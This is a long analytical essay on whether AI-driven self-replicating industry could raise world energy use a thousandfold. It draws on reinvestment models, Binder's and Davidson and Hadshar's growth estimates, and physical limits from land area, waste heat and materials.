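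No law of physics outright forbids an economy with several times today's world output per atom, because economic value is not made of atoms. Some readers objected that growing creativity could improve life indefinitely without more material, and Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. In the original essay, he had allowed that such an economy was imaginable, but only after a transformation much greater than anything in human history. He thought it more likely that people would run out of new ideas and resources. *This can go on pt 1*, a reply that looks for ways to keep growth going, agrees that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years is too much.

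Murphy expects growth to slow and stop. Karnofsky thinks that is one of several possibilities, and not the most likely. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted only a couple of centuries, and growth has sped up over thousands of years. He cites a model by his colleague David Roodman that fits a curve to this history. The curve reaches infinite growth this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean that growth would be as fast as possible until it hit some limit. He acknowledges a dispute about whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve. The third possibility, besides slowing or accelerating growth, is collapse, a catastrophe after which civilisation never regains its present rate of growth.

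Explosive growth would come from the ability to copy minds, as AI or as digital versions of people. In *The Most Important Century*, the Cold Takes series that includes the essay, Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Explosive growth would soon hit limits. He calculated that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

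Both men are right that growth at any steady rate must end, but that is little evidence against a thousandfold rise in energy use. The Sun's total output is about 2 × 10^13 times humanity's present energy use. Reaching it would take about 44 doublings, while a thousandfold rise takes only ten. To conclude that energy use will level off within a few multiples of today's, one needs a reason for growth to stop in the first two or three doublings, and the number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't provide one.

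Energy statistics give some support to stagnation, unlike Karnofsky's long history of output. Growth in energy use has slowed since the 1970s, which, taken alone, could suggest that the growth phase is already fading. But if slow population growth is the limit, as Shulman and Erdil argue, we would expect this slowdown until machines can do people's work. Karnofsky's argument already includes machines that can be copied, and they are the main reason he takes explosive growth seriously.

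### Doing more with less

The third reason for a plateau is that a very advanced society might prefer to become smaller and more efficient. John Smart, an American futurist, developed the idea in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012). He observed that the most complex systems have become denser and faster over time, from galaxies to planets, living cells, brains and computer chips. He called this trend STEM compression, because each new system does more with less space, time, energy and matter. Smart proposed that every civilisation that survives long enough will follow the trend, living in ever smaller computers until it reaches densities like those of a black hole. Such a civilisation would have little interest in colonising the galaxy and would be invisible to its neighbours.

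Milan Ćirković made a more modest case in *Against the Empire* (2008). He contrasted civilisations that expand, like empires, with compact ones that improve what they have, like city-states. He thought an advanced society of machines was more likely to resemble a city-state. On this view, the Kardashev scale is a poor measure of advancement, because a civilisation could advance enormously without moving up it. Ćirković still considered the scale useful for astronomers, who can only find civilisations that are visible from far away. The cosmologist John Barrow suggested an alternative scale that ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from everyday objects down to atoms and beyond.

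This reason for expecting a plateau applies to machines better than the others do. The 19 TW of energy used today could power about 950 billion artificial minds, more than 100 for every living person, if each used 20 watts, as a brain does. If each used 700 watts, roughly what an H100 chip draws, it could power 27 billion. AI could therefore change a great deal without a large increase in energy use, although these calculations ignore the energy that people and factories need.

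However, they do not show that anyone would stop there. If running one more mind is profitable, making it cheaper to run makes it more profitable, and the owner may well run more. Each doubling of efficiency postpones the need for more energy by one doubling of the economy. Going from 700 watts to 20 provides about five doublings. A millionfold improvement would provide about 20, which would last about 700 years in an economy that doubles every 35 years and 20 years in one that doubles annually.

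Smart's hypothesis also has to hold for almost every civilisation. If most turned inward and a few expanded, astronomers would see the few that expanded, and over time those few would hold most of the resources. Smart thought the trend was strong enough that all civilisations would follow it. His main evidence is that astronomers have detected no other civilisations, but this would be equally expected if no others existed.

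The same difficulty arises on Earth, where energy use would keep growing if even one group of machines or one government kept building. Machines that copied themselves as fast as they could would soon outnumber those that did not. Karnofsky considers this problem at the scale of the galaxy. In Cold Takes, his reasons why humanity's descendants might never spread through it include that nobody wants to, or that those who don't want to expand stop those who do. If machines can copy themselves, energy use would probably level off for good only if those who wanted to keep expanding were stopped.

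## How fast an industry that builds itself can double

If nobody stops machines from copying themselves, the date of a thousandfold rise in energy use depends mostly on how long each copy takes to make. Kokotajlo's forecast holds only if the machine economy doubles every few months or faster. Past growth rates cannot show whether that is possible, because they come from industries that needed human workers.

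### A model of reinvestment

Suppose an industry puts a fraction *f* of its output into new capacity, and each piece of capacity takes a time *T* to produce as much as it cost to build. If *K* is the industry's present capacity, then

d*K*/d*t* = (*f*/*T*) *K*

Capacity grows exponentially at the rate *f*/*T*, so it doubles in

ln 2 × *T*/*f* ≈ 0.69 *T*/*f*

For solar power, energy payback time can stand in for *T*. It is about a year for today's silicon panels. If the panels' owners use 30% of the output to make more panels, capacity doubles every 0.69 × 1/0.3 = 2.3 years, and a thousandfold rise takes about 23 years. If they use all of it, capacity doubles in a little over eight months and rises a thousandfold in about seven years.

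These figures ignore wear and delay. Panels that last 25 years lose roughly 4% of their capacity a year, which cuts growth from 30% to 26% and stretches the 23 years to 27. Delay matters because an industry pays for new capacity some time before that capacity starts work, when the industry was smaller. If the wait is *L*, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = (*f*/*T*) *e*^(−*gL*)

With a wait of one year and no wear, 30% growth falls to 24%, and the thousandfold rise takes 29 years.

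Construction delays matter far more when growth is fast, as Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of calculations about automated economies. If capacity repaid its cost in a month and its owners reinvested everything, it would double every three weeks with no delay, but only every two months with an average delay of three months. A three-month delay is about the best that builders manage now. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder takes the average delay to be half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually.

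Energy payback gives only a lower bound on the doubling time, because an industry with plenty of electricity still needs furnaces, mines, machine tools, and human or automated labor to run them. Binder estimates that even if energy were free, an automated American economy would need about five and a half months to double.

### How the starting size changes the task

A robot economy that begins with a share *s* of present world energy use needs log₂(1,000/*s*) doublings to reach a thousand times the present total. If it starts with all of present energy use, it needs about ten doublings, and would have to double every 3.6 months to finish in three years. If it starts with 0.1%, as in the earlier example, it needs about twenty, and would have to double every 1.8 months.

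In the reinvestment model, with all output reinvested and an average wait of three months, capacity would have to take only about 89 days in the first case and 25 days in the second to produce as much output as was used to build it. Solar panels take about a year to generate just the energy used to make them.

Ordinary factories can keep adding to a seed robot economy as it grows. If the robot economy doubled every year on its own, it would take ten years to grow from 0.1% of world energy use to 100%. If ordinary industry also added capacity equal to 1% of world energy use each year, it would take about six years, even starting from nothing. This outside help speeds up early growth but makes little difference once the robot economy is larger than the rest of the economy.

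### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates the starting pace of growth and how it would change. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They expect AI to automate intellectual work first, then physical work in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones, and AI instruction might close most of that gap. Better-run firms and former office workers moving into manual jobs would add to the gain. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would reach about ten times its present level within a few years.

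That estimate looks high. Binder's figures suggest that running every existing machine every hour of the week would only about double output, so most of a tenfold rise would have to come from new machines and power plants. Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. David Manheim thought the estimate might instead be too low, since a few workers could be many times better than average. Benjamin Todd replied that studies find such extreme differences mainly in elite intellectual jobs.

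In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect a doubling time of around a year, as opposed to a month or a decade, with today's physical technology but unlimited AI labour.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If a robot costs half as much, the same output builds twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double in related industries before costs halved. It took 1 to 2.5 doublings in computer hardware, 2 to 10 in energy, 1 to 10 in chemicals and about 3 in the whole economy. They concluded that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

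This acceleration greatly changes the date. The table starts with a one-year doubling time, halves it in steps and stops at two weeks. All its entries are calculated by arithmetic.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years to 1,000 times today, starting from the whole economy | Years to 1,000 times today, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
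| Growth never speeds up | 10 | 20 |

Starting small adds little time if robots get cheaper as fast as Davidson and Hadshar expect, because the last ten doublings go by quickly. If robots get cheaper more slowly, starting small doubles the wait. The learning rate therefore matters more than the starting size, and it is also less certain. The historical figures come from industries whose engineers had years between doublings. An industry that doubled every month would leave little time to find out what went wrong with one generation of machines before building the next. However, one commenter argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each doubling than human engineers do.

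The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones partly because they have more surface per gram through which to absorb material. Bacteria can double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar thought bacteria might be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy and preferred animals with brains as a guide. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggested that the shortest doubling time robots could ever reach was days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson later discussed the case for weekly doublings with the philosopher Will MacAskill.

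Some readers thought these doubling times were too long. One asked why evolution should have found the shortest possible doubling time, when nobody treats a cheetah's speed as the limit for vehicles. Others expected a superintelligence to skip robots and go directly to nanotechnology. Another reader objected to such fast growth because robot factories would still need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar.

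The most specific objection was that a factory running on solar panels cannot double much faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them. The commenter who raised it cited a review of published energy payback times, which average about one to four years depending on the type of panel. Another commenter pointed to duckweed, as Shulman did, to show that no law of physics requires doubling to take a year. But duckweed cannot power a steel mill, so answering the objection requires a design for a power system that recovers the energy used to build it just as quickly.

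### What existing factories could do without workers

A more detailed calculation by Binder supports the one-year figure for the start of the robot stage. He used the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He replaced all human labour in them with robots and computers, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries could expand using existing methods. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17% in such an economy.

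The table gives his results for factories that run day and night, as in a war. Each row includes the allowances in the rows above it.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.85 | 10 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 |
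| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 |

Robots make little difference here because Binder assumes they cost $30,000 each. A robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to 18. Binder's shorter account, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), says a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, which understates the effect he calculated.

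Switching from fossil fuels to solar power slows growth by about the same amount, to a doubling every 18 months before accounting for delays and consumption. That figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed with a reader is too little. The solar figure is still more relevant to a thousandfold rise in energy use than the fossil-fuel figures, because oil would run short after a few doublings.

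Today's economy also has the wrong mix of factories for rapid growth. Binder estimates that even if AI could do all work now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects an automated economy that reinvests half its output to double every 20 months. If each of the other eight doublings needed for the thousandfold rise took 20 months, the rise would come about 19 years after full automation, or later if solar panels had to supply the power. This is much slower than Kokotajlo expects, but still well before Erdil's 2177 unless automation itself took more than a century.

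An industry using existing technology might double faster if its owners chose methods that suited cheap labour. They could leave out offices and drivers' cabs, build equipment to last a few years instead of thirty, and return to some older methods. A steel mill of 1947, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which makes it easier to copy when workers cost almost nothing. Binder estimates that such changes together would give a doubling time of four to eight months, though he is less sure of several of the inputs. At that pace, ten doublings would take three to seven years, plus the time to build the right factories.

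The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a broadly similar conclusion from theory. They find that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate, but automating research alone might not.

Input-output tables are a good guide to how much steel and electricity a larger industry needs, but they are less useful for finding a single scarce machine because they group many products together. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would limit growth, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not at the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more plants at once could make up for slow construction. He added that he had not studied this in detail and that there could be a bottleneck within one of the tables' broader categories. The reader's suspicion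 is reasonable at least for the first few years, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

The calculation also assumes full automation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, but given Binder's work, anyone who accepts full automation and still expects growth of a few percent a year has to explain which industry would slow the others down.

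### How short the payback time could become

In Binder's tables for a solar-powered economy, the electricity industry takes by far the longest to make back what went into building it. It needs 1.6 years, compared with about 19 days for steel and 10 for computing. He therefore asked how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it if engineers designed it to be copied quickly.

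Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's design is a thin plastic film with a light-absorbing layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out over the ground. The whole system, including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. When the energy needed to build the factories is included, the system could double in 13 days, or 16 with construction delays. Even if transport and waiting added twelve days to each step in the supply chain, the doubling time would stay within about a month.

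This design fills a gap in the duckweed argument and makes it hard to claim that solar energy payback rules out doubling within weeks. But nobody has built such a system, and the film depends on perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers do not yet use at scale in this form. Binder developed the design with the help of an AI model and warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

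It also covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and more elaborate manufacturing, and Binder thinks they could limit growth more than energy does. If the power system could double every 16 days but robots only every six months, the whole economy would double every six months.

### Solar power, bombers and fruit flies

Solar power is the best existing example of fast growth in energy supply. World capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to one terawatt in 2022 and two in 2024, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If a panel takes one year to produce the energy used to make it, growth at that pace uses about 28% of the panels' output, close to the 30% in the first example. Solar panels produced a little over 1% of the world's energy in 2024, so they would need about 16 more doublings, or 40 years at the same speed, to produce a thousand times that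 year's world total.

The solar industry did this with human workers, and machines might do better, but the industry is far from reproducing itself. It depends on coal-fired electricity, on glass and aluminium from other industries, and on customers who pay with money earned elsewhere. The rest of the economy can easily supply all this while solar is small. After sixteen more doublings, the solar industry would be the main customer of all its suppliers, and they would have to double as well.

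Wartime production has the same limitation. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years, while the whole economy grew by only about 75%. Most of the increase came from moving workers, metal and factories out of other uses, which an economy can do only once. The war is therefore a fair guide to how fast a robot industry could get started, especially if governments wanted it badly, but a poor guide to the later doublings, when there is nothing left to convert.

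The robot industry is growing more slowly than solar power. Epoch AI found that robot output doubles about every three years, and that the stock of robots took six years to double. These figures reflect demand for robots that cannot yet do most jobs. That demand would change greatly if AI could control robots well, so the present pace is weak evidence of how fast the industry could grow, though any acceleration would have to start from it.

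A few engineers have tried to design a complete self-copying factory. In 1980 a NASA study sketched one for the Moon, with a seed of about 100 tonnes that would use sunlight and lunar soil to build a copy of itself in roughly a year. NASA never built it, and the one-year copying time was largely a design target. The plan also allowed for some hard-to-make parts, such as electronics, to come from Earth. The study is useful mainly because it shows which parts are hard to copy, and critics of Binder's estimates worry about those same parts.

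A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worked out a more modest version, a machine shop that makes machine shops. He expected its equipment to double in about a year with human staff. His estimate fell to about five weeks if the shop ran around the clock, used shorter-lived equipment and everything was made five times smaller. Many machines work faster when they are smaller because tools and materials travel shorter distances, but some, including ovens and electric motors, do not. He described his analysis as cruder than Binder's.

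As Shulman argues, living things show that fast copying is physically possible. But a fruit fly, like the farmed chickens he cites, lives on food that other organisms have made, whereas a factory has to make its materials from rock and air. Organisms also don't have to smelt metal, and Binder notes that algae cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Biology is therefore weak evidence about how fast machines made of steel and silicon can multiply, though it is better evidence for a technology that is largely biological. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* proposed such a technology, in which the tissue of insects bred in huge numbers would merge into larger working creatures, but nobody knows how to make these.

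### Whether the machines could do without people

All the short doubling times assume that people no longer limit the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when that might be true. They discussed "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

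Lee expected ten to twenty years to pass between a working prototype of a humanoid robot and 100 million to a billion affordable ones. He based this partly on Starship, a company whose small delivery robots he had written about six years earlier, when they seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee could not say exactly why, but guessed that the reasons were some mix of repairs, human help and thin profits.

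Lee's estimate for mass production implies roughly the annual doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect. Manufacturers now make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and if output doubled every year, the total would reach 100 million in about 12 years and a billion in about 16. Lee differs from Davidson, Hadshar and Cotra mainly over how long it will take to make a robot worth mass-producing.

Cotra thinks today's robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it. A human body works for decades and heals itself, whereas a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Reliability directly affects the doubling time. Binder's $30,000 robot repays its cost in six weeks, so one that wore out after a week would never pay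 for itself, however cheaply AI could control it.

They also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of people know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about profit is more convincing for chip factories than for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation is less profitable. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn new jobs as needed.

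A thousandfold rise in energy use requires nearly complete automation. Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs. Binder observes that if people must still do one task in twenty, they can all move to that task, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. By the same reasoning, 99% automation allows a hundredfold rise, and a thousandfold rise needs 99.9% unless the human workforce also grows. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by the time those tasks limit growth. If Lee is right that the last 1% is much harder to automate, energy use could rise a hundredfold within a couple of decades, but growth could then slow well short of the thousandfold threshold.

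### Observations that would change these estimates

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if their hands were still poor, because factories could adapt their equipment to clumsier workers. He cares most about what the robots cost and how easily owners can repair them. Cotra would forecast a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to map the whole supply chain for AI and count the people essential to it, who she guesses now number in the tens of millions.

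If specialised robots bolted to factory floors took over more of the work while humanoid robots remained rare, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would take it as a sign that people will keep the jobs between the machines.

The best evidence about the doubling time would come from robot factories. If robot output doubled every year for several years, while each robot took fewer and fewer hours of human work to make, that would support Davidson and Hadshar's starting estimate. A factory complex that made most of its own replacement machinery within a year, including motors and electronics, would be stronger evidence for the fast view. Supporting Kokotajlo's dates would take still more evidence, namely that the robot industry's doubling time was visibly getting shorter.

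It would be evidence for slower growth if AI had been able to do nearly all remote work for five years and robot output was still doubling only every three years. Cheap intellectual labour would then evidently not be enough to speed up manufacturing. At that pace, twenty doublings from a small starting base would take sixty years.

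## How much energy and material the Earth can supply, and how much heat it can shed

However fast machines can copy themselves, they need a source of energy and a way to get rid of heat. The Earth can support a tenfold rise in energy use. A hundredfold rise would take up a large share of the land or noticeably warm the climate, and a thousandfold rise would run into physical limits on both land and heat.

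### Sunlight and the area needed to catch it

Sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth's cross-section is 127.5 million square kilometres, so it intercepts about 173,000 TW. That is about 9,000 times the 19 TW that people use now, or 8,500 times the older total for 2022.

One commenter on Habryka's dialogue put the sunlight reaching the Earth at only 2,000 times present energy use. The figure came from a document that multiplied the average sunlight over day, night and all latitudes, 342 watts per square metre, by the area of the Earth's disc. Because that average already spreads the light over the whole globe, it should be multiplied by the globe's surface area, which is four times that of the disc. This gives about 174,000 TW.

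Clouds and other bright surfaces reflect about 30% of this light back to space, and the air absorbs some of the rest. On average, about 185 watts per square metre reach the surface, or 94,000 TW in all. According to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, today's solar cells turn roughly 20% of the light into electricity, or about 37 watts per square metre. At that rate, a thousandfold rise in energy use would require 514 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the Earth's entire surface of 510 million, oceans included.

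Solar panels that could supply all the energy the world uses now would cover about half a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Supplying ten times as much energy would take 5 million square kilometres, a little over half the Sahara, and a hundred times as much would take 51 million, a third of all land.

Real solar farms need more space because their rows of panels are set apart. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that solar power for 100 gigawatts of data centres would occupy 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, or 10 to 20 watts per square metre of land. Kopparapu and colleagues estimate that panels on 2.4% of the Earth's land could have met human energy needs in 2022, which implies only about 6 watts per square metre. At yields of 6 to 20 watts per square metre, a tenfold rise in energy use would take between 6% and 22% of the land.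 A hundredfold rise would take at least 64%, and at the lowest yield more than twice the Earth's land area.

*Macroeconomic dynamics* puts the physical limit on the efficiency of any solar device at about 70%. Even with cells at that limit, a thousandfold rise in energy use would require 147 million square kilometres, almost exactly the land area of the Earth. Wind, rivers and plants can't add much to the total because they get their energy from the same sunlight. According to *Waste Heat and Habitability*, radioactive decay inside the Earth releases about 0.074 watts per square metre, or 38 TW, which is only twice present energy use.

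### Fuels in the ground and the sea

The commenter who gave a thousandfold rise less than a 0.1% chance also estimated that known reserves of oil, gas and coal would last 250 years at present rates, and therefore three months at a thousand times the rate. Both figures are too high, apparently because he added together how long each fuel would last at the rate people burn it, which is about 50 years for oil, 50 for gas and 140 for coal. If the three fuels had to supply all the world's energy, they would last about 60 years, or about three weeks after a thousandfold rise. A hundred times the known reserves would last only six years at that rate.

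Present reactors use less than 1% of the energy in uranium, but breeder reactors can turn most of the rest into fuel. With such improvements, the commenter allowed 1,000 to 2,000 years of supply at present energy use, or one to two years at a thousand times that rate. The sea contains far more uranium, some 4.5 billion tonnes, enough for breeders to supply a thousand times present energy use for about 600 years. Fusion of the heavy hydrogen in seawater could do so for millions of years. Nobody extracts uranium from the sea commercially or runs a fusion power plant, but if machines became able to do either, the limit would be heat rather than fuel.

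### What waste heat does to the temperature

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it to space. This heat now averages 0.037 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7 watts per square metre, some 70 times as much.

*Waste Heat and Habitability*, by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, gives a simple formula for the warming. It relies on the fact that a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

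Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1]

Here *T*₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvins (15 °C), and *Q* is the waste heat per square metre. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, and *A* is the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects, 30%. The table's entries are all calculated from the formula, for energy from nuclear fuel or any other source that would otherwise have stayed stored.

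| Energy use | Area of 20% efficient panels | Waste heat if nuclear (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today | 5 million km² | 0.37 | 0.1 °C |
| 100 times today | 51 million km² | 3.7 | 1.1 °C |
| 1,000 times today | 514 million km² | 37 | 11 °C |

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps just under 4 watts per square metre, about as much as the waste heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to warm the Earth by about 3 °C, because warmer air holds more water vapour and other feedbacks add to the effect. A hundredfold rise in energy use, if supplied by nuclear power, would probably cause about the same warming. The formula leaves out these feedbacks and underestimates even modest warming. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation of waste heat over the United States and western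 Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

At a thousand times present energy use, feedbacks could make the planet uninhabitable through a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and their vapour traps ever more heat. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that some climate models reach this state if sunlight strengthens by 10%, while others do so only above 21%. Those increases are equivalent to 24 and 50 watts of waste heat per square metre. A thousandfold rise in energy use would release 37 watts per square metre, which is within that range.

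The ocean would delay the warming only briefly. Heat at that rate would initially warm its top 100 metres by almost 3 °C a year, so the heat would matter even in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the whole rise takes only a few years.

Engineers could try to offset the heat from energy use by reflecting sunlight, with particles in the upper air or a shade in space. Abbot and Malani argue that this can't sustain endless growth, since blocking all sunlight would only slightly postpone the limit. But it could offset the heat from a fixed increase in energy use. For a thousandfold rise, this would mean blocking about 16% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which would leave less light for crops and solar panels.

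### Why solar panels on the ground add less heat

A solar panel uses light that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. The electricity turns into heat somewhere else, but the planet gains only the extra light the panel absorbs by being darker than the ground. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal panel, which reflected nothing and converted all its light to electricity, would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplied.

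Real panels convert much less light, so the advantage depends on where they are installed. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an additional 25% of the incoming sunlight. If it converts 20% of the incoming sunlight to electricity, it adds 1.25 watts of heat for each watt supplied. A nuclear reactor releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, more than twice as much. Over dark seawater, the same panel would add almost no heat.

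If completely black panels covered the whole Earth, they would absorb at most about 24 watts per square metre more than the surface does now. They would supply almost a thousand times present energy use and add about two thirds as much heat as the same amount of nuclear energy, but nobody could live or farm under them.

When solar power collected in space is used on Earth, all of that energy adds new heat to the planet, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

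### When steady growth would reach the heat limit

At ordinary growth rates, waste heat is a problem for later centuries. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He does not expect growth to last that long, and thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

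Murphy overstates how large waste heat is today relative to the energy imbalance that is warming the planet. He puts it at a tenth of the imbalance, but he divides the heat by the area of the Earth's disc and compares it with an imbalance averaged over the whole surface. Waste heat is about 1/27 of the imbalance. At his growth rate, the two would become equal about 40 years later than his figure implies.

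Balbi and Lingam took three possible temperature thresholds for a planet's habitability from earlier research. The table uses their formula to convert these thresholds into multiples of present energy use. The last two columns are arithmetic and leave out feedbacks, so the real dates would be earlier.

| Warming | Likely effect | Multiple of present use | Years from now at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
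| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 550 | 320 |
| 12 °C | Much of the Earth too hot for people and other placental mammals | 1,130 | 355 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts losing its water | 4,600 | 425 |

The last threshold comes only about a century after the first, because energy use has to double just three more times to reach it. Balbi and Lingam find that even at growth of around 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which they date to about 1800 for humanity. To last, a civilisation would have to stop growing or move its energy use off the planet.

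Slower growth in energy use would delay a runaway greenhouse by centuries. Abbot and Malani expect one after about 300 years if energy use grows by 2.3% a year. If world population stopped growing while income per person and energy efficiency kept rising at recent rates, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year. They estimate that a runaway greenhouse would then take 1,500 to 2,000 years, although their formula gives about 1,300 to 1,440.

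### Rock, silver and copper

People extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year, including crops, fuels, ores, sand and gravel. If extraction rose a thousandfold along with energy use, it would remove the equivalent of 25 centimetres of rock from all the land on Earth every year. The crust is thick enough to last more than 100,000 years at that rate, but extraction would destroy most of the living surface in the first year.

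Extraction need not rise in proportion to energy use, because a power plant needs most of its materials only once. Today's solar panels weigh about 11 kilograms per square metre, mostly glass and aluminium. The panels for a tenfold rise in energy use would weigh 57 billion tonnes, equal to about seven months of extraction at the present rate, and the panels for a hundredfold rise would equal nearly six years of extraction. Binder's plastic film would weigh far less but would need replacing every year.

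Scarce metals would run short first. Solar cells contain about 10 milligrams of silver for each watt of peak capacity. A tenfold rise in energy use supplied by such cells would require about 10 million tonnes of silver, while known reserves are around 600,000 tonnes. Solar plants also use roughly three tonnes of copper per megawatt, so the same rise would require three times the known copper reserves.

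Murphy warns that reserves of copper, cobalt and lithium cannot be relied on for centuries of easy supply. However, reserves include only what miners have found and could extract at a profit now, and machines that cost almost nothing to run could mine much poorer ores. Abbot and Malani also argue from past experience that producers switch away from scarce inputs. Manufacturers can already replace silver with copper in solar cells, and copper with aluminium in cables. Silicon, aluminium and iron make up about 40% of the Earth's crust. A silver shortage would therefore probably delay growth while manufacturers redesigned their products, but the land and heat limits would remain.

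### Collectors in orbit

A panel in space that always faces the Sun produces about seven times as much power as the average panel on the ground. A thousandfold rise in energy use would take 70 million square kilometres of 20% efficient panels, an area about half the size of the Earth's land. In low orbit, they would form an unbroken ring almost 1,500 kilometres wide. Machines that used the power in space would also have to radiate the heat there. Forethought calculates that a two-sided radiator at 20 °C sheds 633 watts per square metre, so the radiators would add 30 million square kilometres.

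The first large users of power in orbit may be data centres. Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites that orbit above the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. SpaceX applied to the American communications regulator in January 2026, according to Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid*. The table separates the companies' aims from the results that Forethought reported in May 2026.

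| Organisation | Aim | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Project Suncatcher, announced November 2025) | Satellites flying about a kilometre apart or closer, linked by light beams | In a ground test, its AI chip survived 20 times the radiation expected in five years |
| SpaceX | Up to a million data-centre satellites | About 2,500 communications satellites launched in 2025, but none of these data centres |
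| Starcloud, a start-up | Modules of about 40 megawatts docked to a central spine | One 60 kg satellite carrying a single H100 chip |

A Chinese group has gone a little further than Starcloud, with 12 working satellites that have run an AI language model.

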